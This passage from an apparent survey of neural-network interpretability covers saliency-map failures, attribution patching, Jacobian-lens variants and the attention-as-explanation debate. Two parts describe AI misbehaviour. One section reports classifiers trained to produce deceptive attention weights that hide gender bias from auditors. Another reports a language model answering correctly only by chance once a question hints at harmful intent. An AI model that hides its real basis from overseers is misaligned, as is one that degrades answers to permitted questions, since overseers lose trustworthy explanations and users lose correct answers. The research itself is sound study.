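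Given these objections, passing the tests is only weak evidence that a saliency method is reliable. If a method fails, its maps still can't show what the network learned from training on that task, but it takes further evidence to tell whether the method is at fault. Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues provided that evidence for guided backpropagation and the positive-only versions of LRP by comparing maps for different classes in the same trained network.

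### Failures on trained networks

People often recommend saliency maps for detecting when a network relies on something it should ignore, such as the fingers in photographs of a fish. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They confirmed that the networks relied on this artifact, and trained others on clean images for comparison.

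Their measures separate situations that earlier evaluations had mixed together. For a user who already knows about the artifact, one measure tests whether the faulty network's map marks it. For a user who doesn't, the available images may not contain the artifact, so the map can raise suspicion only by differing from a sound network's map of the same image. A last measure counts false alarms, where a sound network's map marks an artifact that the network doesn't use.

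The maps did not help when the artifact was unknown. Background blur was especially hard to detect, unsurprisingly, since a heat map shows where something is and blur is everywhere except on the object. The maps also gave false alarms, because a conspicuous tag has sharp edges and several methods highlight edges whether or not the network uses them. The experiment also tested explanations based on human concepts or influential training examples, which were no better at revealing an unknown artifact. This result counts against saliency maps more than a failed randomization test does, because it tests them on a task people actually use them for.

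A theorem suggests that some of these failures are unavoidable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, consider methods with two properties. The first is completeness. If φⱼ is the attribution of input j and x′ is the baseline, then

Σⱼ φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − f(x′)

The second property is linearity, which means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution that its own function would get. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides credit using a rule from game theory.

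A model with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two functions:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x up to x = ½, and 2 − x after that

Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution is 1 in both cases. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g, so the attribution alone doesn't show which way the output will move. By linearity, the same problem occurs in models with many inputs, because adding functions of other inputs leaves this attribution unchanged.

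The general result concerns anyone who uses the attributions to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near x. Let sensitivity be the probability of accepting the first claim when it is true, and specificity the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each for the least favourable model. If the class of models is rich enough, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores exactly 1. A class is "rich enough", roughly, if it contains models that behave as required near x and whose behavior elsewhere can be adjusted to keep the attributions the same. ReLU networks easily meet this condition.

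This is a worst-case result, so integrated gradients may still do better than chance on a typical trained network. The result also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. In the example, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, and it correctly predicts the effect of a small change in x. Running the model again at a slightly larger x would also answer the question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a specific question about the model, then considering whether repeated runs can answer it. Repeated runs often do this better than an attribution method.

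### Gradients as a shortcut for patching

Researchers who study the internals of language models did have a definite question. They wanted to know which activation patches would change a model's output, and by how much. Let a be the original activation, a′ the replacement, and L a score for the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". The effect of the patch is L(a′) − L(a). Measuring it exactly takes a separate run for every component, which is slow in a large model. But the first term of a Taylor series approximates it:

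L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The method Neel Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* (2023) needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components there are, because the backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once. The formula is gradient times input, with the difference between the two runs in place of the input.

The approximation misses the same effects that the gradient misses, as the toy film-review network shows. Patching the second neuron from the "not good" run into the "good" run changes h₂ from 0 to 0.5. The gradient is −8, so the estimate is −4, which matches the true effect. If we patch the input x₂ from 0 to 1 instead, the gradient is 0 and so is the estimate, although the true effect is still −4.

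Integrated gradients corrects this error as it corrected saturation. Along the line from x₂ = 0 to x₂ = 1, the gradient is 0 for the first half and −8 for the second, so its average is −4. Completeness, which did not help with the question in the theorem, is what this question requires, because the effect of a patch is a difference between two outputs. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) adapted the idea to language models in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They average gradients at several points between the embeddings of the two input texts, rather than along a separate line for each component. This limits the computation needed, but the result is no longer exact, as it was in the toy calculation.

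Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, studied cases where attribution patching misses an important component. Some occur when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of a token's attention goes to one place and a small change makes no difference. Others occur when a component's direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, so that small errors in the two make the total misleading. They proposed a correction for each. Such corrections cannot remove errors in activation patching itself, such as the illusion in which a patch works through a normally dormant pathway.

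LRP also returned in a modified form. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the trouble with gradient times input in transformers to attention and normalization. A normalization step divides a token's list of numbers by a measure of its overall size, so doubling the whole list changes nothing. As a result, the entries times their gradients add up to zero, even if every entry matters. The modified LRP treats the divisor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass, so that the attributions no longer cancel.

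In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues used LRP rules in attribution patching. They compared the estimates with the results of activation patching, a check that was not available for heat maps over images. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, an older language model, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with the LRP rules. The estimates from ordinary gradients were worthless for those layers, which is a serious warning about attribution patching. Still, attribution methods as a whole have done well in comparisons. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of four tasks and five models that compares ways of finding the components responsible for a behaviour. Attribution methods were among the best, together with methods that learn which components can be switched off.

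### The Jacobian lens

Attribution patching scores each component but doesn't show what the component represents. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that uses gradients to translate activations into words. They call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a table of gradients. In this case it records how each number in a token's activation at layer ℓ affects each number in the final layer, at the same token or a later one. The lens averages these tables over the token positions t, over all later positions t′ and over 1,000 prompts:

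J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and passes the result through the model's own last step, a matrix W_U that gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The highest-scoring tokens are the words the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Unlike SmoothGrad, the J-lens averages over unrelated inputs, which removes what is specific to one prompt and leaves a single fixed matrix for each layer.

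Two older lenses make the advantage of gradients clearer. The logit lens applies W_U directly to a middle layer, as if J_ℓ changed nothing. It works well near the end of the model and poorly near the beginning, where the model encodes information differently. The tuned lens trains a linear map to predict the model's final output from the activation. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, explains that a trained map picks up everything that usually accompanies a concept, including information the model has not yet computed, whereas a gradient measures the effect of slightly increasing the concept itself.

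The simplest check was to change the activation that the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the activation's components along the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" and left everything else unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger set of trials, with categories such as countries and animals, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

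That result partly follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on the model's words. A further experiment tested whether other directions could have the same effect. The researchers derived a direction for each concept from the model's activations when someone asks about that concept, without using the lens. They split each direction into a part made up of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping along it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder at the same strength.

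Stronger evidence comes from words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model presumably has to identify France before answering Paris. Swapping the lens direction for France changes the answer, and in the middle layers it does so more effectively than swapping the direction for Paris. If the two directions simply overlapped, this difference should not appear. In a review, Nanda finds this persuasive, although in a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

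The lens can still miss a concept that takes more than one token to write, because it has only one direction per token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and Barez and colleagues put the most informative range in Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth. Nanda expects the lens to produce false positives as well as omissions, and to cause more trouble when used for interventions than for reading. Removing an imprecise direction takes out only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also adds more of the error. In experiments that steer a model and then sample its text, suppressing the direction for "fake", for instance, may also just stop the model from writing the word, which then changes everything it writes afterwards.

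Outside tests have been less favourable. A commenter on Nanda's review used a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had followed a hint without saying so. It scored 0.746 on new data, against 0.690 for a baseline that only counts words, and the gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The first fit used only 30 text sequences, but a second with 150 changed little. At most layers of the small model, the J-lens ranked the correct answer hundreds or thousands of places down the list. The method may need a larger model, since both are tiny by current standards, or the fit may still have been too poor.

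### Noisy gradients in the early layers

If the lens shows noise in the early layers, either those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or they do, but the gradients are too inaccurate to find it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* argues for the second explanation. A gradient for an early layer passes back through almost the entire model, and errors build up on the way.

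The R-lens keeps the J-lens formula but changes the backward pass, using three rules from LRP. The first treats the divisor in normalization as a constant, as Ali and colleagues did. The second does the same for a factor in SiLU, a common alternative to ReLU that multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. The third applies where the model multiplies two numbers, u and v. Gradient times input assigns the full product uv to each of them, which doubles the total, so the rule assigns half of uv to each. Ordinary linear layers keep their usual gradients, including negative entries, so the R-lens doesn't use the positive-only rules that made some LRP maps collapse in the tests by Sixt and colleagues.

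The researchers checked whether the expected intermediate word appared among a lens's top ten tokens, using two-step factual questions, foreign-language prompts, misspellings, rhymes and passages that hint at a concept. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each of the two designs they tested, and its lead grew with model size. On the name "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 20. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens showed "against" at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it.

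An early readout could be an association that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers removed the direction for the intermediate word on 30 two-step questions and measured how often the model still answered correctly. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, except on two smaller models when the direction was removed only from the first half of the layers. This supports the claim that the early directions matter to the answer. But the post reports no comparison with randomized layers, so it is unclear how much of an early "basketball" readout is already present in the embedding of "Jordan". Many of the other early readouts repeat the current token or something close to it.

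The latest version, the J++ lens, addresses a different source of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) developed it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and described it in *Circuits Updates* in October. The J-lens gives every token position equal weight, so positions with very noisy gradients spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these averages with learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens after the calculation. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes.

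Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor, but they give no scores in their short update and ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Filtering the output also makes a list of words look cleaner without making the underlying matrix more accurate, so readability alone is a poor measure of progress, as it was for guided backpropagation. By late November there were enough variants for a blogger who writes as mischief (2026) to draw a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*, which also refers readers to WorkspaceBench, a new benchmark for comparing such lenses.

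## Attention weights as explanations, disputed from 2019

A saliency map requires an extra calculation after a network makes its prediction. Many language models seem to make this step unnecessary because they already compute an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, for each word of the input. By the late 2010s, researchers routinely displayed these weights as a heat map over the text and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction. In 2019, several groups tested whether this was justified. They disagreed about what the results meant and what standard an explanation should meet.

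### Why the weights looked like a free explanation

Attention lets a model combine information from many tokens. Suppose the model has computed a list of numbers hᵢ, the hidden state, for each token i. It gives each token a score eᵢ, turns the scores into weights αᵢ, and uses the weights to average the hidden states:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The exponential turns every score into a positive number, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Each weight is therefore a token's share of the average c. In a simple text classifier, the final layer receives only c.

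The score measures how well a hidden state matches a query q, a second list of numbers that represents what the model is looking for. One common version multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the square root of their length m:

eᵢ = hᵢ · q / √m

When a model answers a question about a text, the query comes from the question. A classifier that reads only one text can use a fixed query that it learns in training.

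Attention weights require no extra computation, and there is exactly one per token. Researchers first developed attention for machine translation, where the weights often linked a word to its translation. This made it natural to read them as showing which words the model was using.

Attention weights are hard to interpret because they apply to hidden states, which can contain information about several words. Most of the models in the dispute were bidirectional LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time in both directions and keep a running summary. In "a terrible film", the hidden state for "film" therefore also contains information about "terrible", so a large weight on "film" may mean that the model relied on "terrible".

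### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the predictions. They trained bidirectional LSTMs on eight classification datasets and two question-answering datasets. The classification tasks included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and detecting drug reactions in tweets or signs of diabetes in hospital discharge summaries.

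For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68 of every 100 pairs, where unrelated rankings would agree on 50. The averages for the other tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and the agreement between attention and deletion was similarly weak. But when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65, which fits the explanation that LSTMs mix information between words.

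Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order in the rankings is arbitrary, and these could lower τ even if the rankings agreed on the words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the same noise should affect the comparison between gradients and deletion, and those two agreed much better with each other on almost every task. They didn't claim that either method gave the correct ranking. Given what later tests showed about gradients, this part of their case proves only that the methods disagree.

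In their other experiments, they changed the attention weights directly. They kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. In many texts, one word had a large weight, yet shuffling barely changed the prediction.

They also searched for the most misleading weights, those that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights with no overlap, and for many texts the search came close to the maximum. One review called a film a waste of time. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a large weight on "waste". Moving that weight to "was", another word in the review, left the probability at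 0.01.

A text with two tokens is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose their hidden states are nearly equal:

h₁ = (1.00, 0.50)

h₂ = (0.98, 0.52)

If two tokens have hidden states h₁ = (1.00, 0.50) and h₂ = (0.98, 0.52), attention weights of (0.9, 0.1) give an average of (0.998, 0.502), and weights of (0.1, 0.9) give (0.982, 0.518). A heat map would highlight the first token in one case and the second in the other, although the final layer receives almost the same numbers. The two averages differ by 0.8(h₁ − h₂), so swapping the weights has little effect when the hidden states are similar, as they tend to be in LSTMs. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes research which found that LSTM hidden states occupy a "narrow cone", pointing in much the same direction, and that predictions change little when the weights are shuffled.

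Diabetes was an exception. In discharge summaries of patients with the disease, a few words were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction. Attention weights can therefore be informative when the evidence is in a few tokens and the model has no substitute for them.

### Removing the highest weights

Jain and Wallace asked whether attention explains a prediction in terms of the words in the text. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a less demanding question: whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance to the prediction, regardless of which words the information in those states came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the hidden states would shrink to sizes that never occurred in training.

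Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. Removing the highest attention weight almost always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and in the few exceptions the two weights tended to be close. This supports using attention as an explanation, but in 84 to 90 per cent of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is surprising, since these models typically spread their attention over ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy probably explains part of it, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

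Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one at a time, from highest to lowest, until the predicted class changed. A ranking that identifies the basis of a decision should need few removals. They repeated the procedure with the weights ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and again with the weights ranked by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The product estimates the effect of removing a weight, as gradient times input does for a pixel, while the weight alone does not reflect how strongly the decision depends on that weight.

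Sixteen of their models passed the text through an LSTM-like or convolutional encoder before the attention layer. For ten of these, the gradient ranking gave a smaller decisive set than attention in more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as attention did. Even the better rankings often required removing a large share of the tokens, sometimes hundreds, which is too many to explain much to a reader.

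Attention weights were much more reliable in models without an encoder. When attention was applied directly to separate word embeddings, the weights predicted importance about as well as gradients, or better, and far fewer of them had to be removed to change the decision. Models whose encoders mixed only neighbouring words gave intermediate results. Jain and Wallace also found higher correlations for their simple encoder. Together, these results are good evidence that much of the unreliability comes from the encoder, before the attention layer.

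### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights independently of those parameters, separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce them. A binary classifier reduces an average IMDB review of about 179 tokens to one number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same result.

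They proposed four tests of their own and ran them on the binary classification tasks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTM with equal attention weights on every token. If it did as well as before, it didn't need attention for that task. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On the two news tasks, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks from the later tests, since changing weights that a model doesn't need is a poor test of attention in general. The result also supports a warning that practitioners may be showing users a heat map for a component that makes no difference to performance.

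**Variation across seeds.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random seeds, which set the initial parameters, and compared their attention weights. For discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied widely between ordinary runs, which makes the large differences found by Jain and Wallace less impressive. For short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), they were surprisingly stable. An alternative heat map for SST is therefore more damaging to the claim that attention explains predictions, because normal training would rarely produce it.

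**Frozen weights in a simpler model.** They replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately and averages the results using weights fixed in advance. If an LSTM's attention weights were arbitrary, they should not help this simpler model. The F1 scores in the table show that they helped it more than weights it learned itself. The last column uses weights from the adversary described below.

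| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, own weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

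This shows that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task. It is weaker evidence about the LSTM, because the weights can help another model without describing how the LSTM reached its decision. The LSTM had also processed the whole text before it set the weights, so they may carry some information about context that the simple model could not have computed.

**End-to-end adversarial training.** Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. For each text, the training objective was

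loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. Unlike the weights that Jain and Wallace found for one text at a time, these had to come from a single set of parameters that worked on every text.

Such models exist. On IMDB, one adversary's weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of about 0.69, and its F1 was 0.905, slightly higher than the original's. On the diabetes task, a similar difference in weights reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Jain and Wallace were right that the effect occurs, but they had exaggerated it, because their search found more extreme weights than any trained model produced for the same change in predictions. The simple model also performed poorly with the adversary's weights on every task except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as a sign that ordinary training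 finds something meaningful that the adversary loses.

### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Jain and Wallace and their critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter, disagreed partly about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention weights provide one possible explanation of a prediction, rather than the only one. If a review contains both "terrible" and "waste of time", two heat maps that each highlight a different phrase can both be fair partial accounts. Jain and Wallace had allowed that a prediction might have several sufficient reasons. They thought a model should then highlight all of them, but conceded that others might be satisfied with one.

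Which view is right depends on the purpose of the heat map. If it only has to give a plausible reason, it doesn't matter that alternatives exist, but people have to be asked whether they find it plausible, and neither team did this. If it has to be faithful, it makes sense to demand a single explanation, or a few similar ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, and say their own adversarial models should concern anyone looking for one true account in the attention weights.

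The two-token example shows that distinguishing "an" explanation from "the" explanation does not fully settle the dispute. The weight of 0.9 exactly describes one step in the calculation, in which the first token supplied 90 per cent of the average. But that token did not necessarily matter more than the second, because either could have taken the other's place. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) approaches the question mathematically and notes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments.

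### Misleading weights from trained models

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can be trained to produce misleading attention weights itself, without anyone altering them afterwards. One classifier used a short biography to predict whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most surgeons in the training data were men, and removing words such as "he" and "Ms." lowered accuracy, indicating that the classifier relied on them. An ordinary LSTM put about half of its attention on these words. A version trained to give them little attention put less than 0.1 per cent on them and was just as accurate.

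Three graduate students read biographies with words highlighted by attention weight and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes 66 per cent of the time with the original weights and never with the misleading ones. They also rated the misleading highlights almost as trustworthy as the originals, because words such as "medicine" still stood out. The finding matters most for audits, since other researchers had used attention to gendered words as evidence of bias in this kind of classifier. However, these models were deliberately trained to produce misleading weights, so the finding does not show that ordinary training does the same.

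Pruthi and colleagues also trained an LSTM classifier to identify a person's gender, which only the pronouns revealed reliably, while putting little attention on those pronouns. When they then set the remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero, the classifier was still right more than 99 per cent of the time, because its encoder had already copied the information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. The accuracy of a similar model without an encoder fell to about 50 per cent.

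### Whether to use saliency instead

Bastings and Filippova (2020) raised a simpler objection to the whole dispute in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They observed that most researchers who used attention as an explanation wanted to tell a model's developer which input words had mattered most, which is what saliency methods are designed to do. Saliency methods usually follow the calculation all the way from the words to the prediction, whereas attention weights describe a single point along the way, after the encoder has mixed the words. Convenience is not much of an argument for attention either, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers sometimes judged attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could have used the gradients instead.

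Their argument is persuasive for that user and that purpose. But it doesn't show that saliency is reliable, as they acknowledge, citing Kindermans and colleagues on shifted inputs. They add that deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the odd input rather than the missing word.

Bastings and Filippova also report the criticism that the early studies chose the wrong task. Text classifiers hardly need attention, as the uniform-weights test had confirmed, but translation quality falls sharply without learned weights. They note that even in translation, another team found that saliency methods matched words with their translations better than attention did. They still considered attention's role inside a model a legitimate research subject, and most of the later progress came from studying that role.

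### Correcting the weights

The critique led to many fixes. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several, including extra guidance for the weights during training, sparse weights that ignore most tokens, and training objectives that tie each hidden state more closely to its own word. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) addresses the problem in the two-token example by penalizing similar hidden states when training an LSTM. The resulting classifiers performed about as well as ordinary ones, and Bastings and Filippova report that removing high-weight tokens changed the classifiers' decisions more easily. This approach makes the explanation more faithful by changing the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

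Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, corrected the measurement instead. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention mechanisms, called heads, that work in parallel. A head first transforms each token's list of numbers xⱼ into a new vector f(xⱼ), and only then takes the weighted sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

A token's contribution is therefore its weight times its vector, αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and Kobayashi and colleagues measure the contribution by the length of this product. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, although a heat map of the weights would show the first token more prominently.

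This explained a puzzling result about BERT. Many of its heads give very large weights to the marker that separates two passages, yet other researchers had found that changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues analysed 992 passages from Wikipedia and found that the marker's vector tends to be shortest where its weight is largest, so its contribution stays small. A head's weights must add up to 1, so even when no other token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and it seems to go to the marker. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors, which the weights alone do not reveal.

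They also tested the correction on German-to-English translation, using sentences in which people had marked the matching words. In the best layer of the model, the alignment error was 29.8 per cent with attention weights and 25.0 per cent with the corrected measure. The corrected measure's error fell between those of two standard alignment programs, 28.4 and 21.0 per cent. Agreement with human markings doesn't prove faithfulness, but the case for the correction rests mainly on the formula, in which the weight is only one of two factors.

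The correction has limits that follow from the same formula. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, but each would still count as a large contribution. The correction also doesn't help with the two-token example, because both hidden states have almost the same length and the scores would still follow the weights. Within a deep model, xⱼ also contains information from tokens other than j.

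### Learning which heads to trust

A large transformer has hundreds of heads, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that this works for some models and badly for others, because many heads do jobs that have little to do with the text the model is writing. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores a piece of the input, s, as

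score(s) = Σ θₕ × (attention of head h to s), summed over all heads h

Suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and an unrelated head gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Averaging the two heads gives the sentences 0.45 and 0.55, so the second looks more important. If AT2 has learned to ignore the unrelated head, it scores the sentences 0.8 and 0.2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the coefficients using ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, they ran the model 32 times, each time removing about half of the tokens at random and recording how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes. This took roughly 64,000 runs in total, but scoring a new answer afterward takes less than half as long as a single run.

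They tested AT2 on three language models with up to eight billion parameters. In one test they removed the five pieces of input with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In another they checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat average attention and a simple gradient method, and it roughly matched a much slower procedure that runs a new set of ablations for every answer. It worked about as well when its training examples came from a general collection instead of the task at hand. The result reverses the outcome Serrano and Smith found for raw weights, but it does not show that attention beats saliency in general, because the gradient method was a basic one.

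In a practical test, AT2 ranked passages for questions from HotpotQA, in which two passages contain the answer and several others are distractions. Keeping only the passages it ranked highest improved the models' answers more than choosing passages by average attention or by 32 new ablations per question. AT2 offers less than the heat maps of 2019 were supposed to. It predicts what would happen if someone removed part of the input, and its predictions are easy to check, but it doesn't show what the model did with that part.

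### Asking why a head attends where it does

An accurate attribution can still explain little. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completing a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model adds "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown that it did so by attending to the first "Sally", but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

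Their method breaks up the attention score itself. A score compares two activations, one at the token that is looking (the query side) and one at the token it might look at (the key side). They split each activation into features, which are directions from a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary. If feature i has strength aᵢ on the query side and feature j has strength bⱼ on the key side, then

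score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × wᵢⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is a fixed number that shows how strongly the head matches the two features. The full formula also includes a constant and an error term for whatever the features fail to capture. Each product raises or lowers the score, so researchers can list the pairs of features that matter most.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the aunt-and-uncle name feature on "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for an aunt. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate when one stops attending. Freezing the attention of the remaining heads more than halved the number of interventions needed.

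The same method showed how the model answers a multiple-choice question. Certain heads attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature and pass on its letter. Moving that feature to a wrong option shifted the model's choice. However, the method explains attention scores, and a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so a full explanation must include why the head gave them little weight. Researchers still have to look for the other tokens' effects by hand.

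*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, November 2025) applied the method to a failure in the same model. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 48.1 per cent, about the same as guessing.

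In 93 per cent of cases the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option, so the model usually did not represent the wrong answer as correct. If the model had selected the correct answer and swapped it at the last moment, the heads that select answers should still have attended more to the correct option. They often did not, so something was interfering with attention.

The researchers traced the interference to a feature that is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. This feature, on the query side, combined with features for harm on the key side to lower the attention score. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature. Because the two effects competed, the correct and incorrect options received similar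 attention, and the incorrect one often received slightly more.

Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. The same correction worked when the researchers applied it only to the query side of some middle-layer heads, which is good evidence that the effect passes through attention. A heat map would have shown attention moving to the wrong option, but not why it moved or what to change.

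The account is incomplete. If harm features on the correct option lower its score, suppressing them there should restore the right answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The harm signal may be spread over more features and layers than the researchers identified, and part of the interaction came from the error term, which has no interpretation. The researchers report no comparison with steering an unrelated feature, and Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

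## Misleading results from neurons, simplified models and patching

Saliency maps and attention weights are used to attribute a model's output to parts of its input. To learn what a network's internal parts do, researchers instead looked at which inputs excite a neuron, studied simplified copies of a model, and overwrote activations to see whether the output changed. Between 2021 and 2023, five papers showed that these methods can lead to clear, convincing but wrong conclusions. In most of the five cases, the measurement was correct but researchers drew the wrong inference from it, so the remedies are mainly extra checks.

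### One neuron, several apparent meanings

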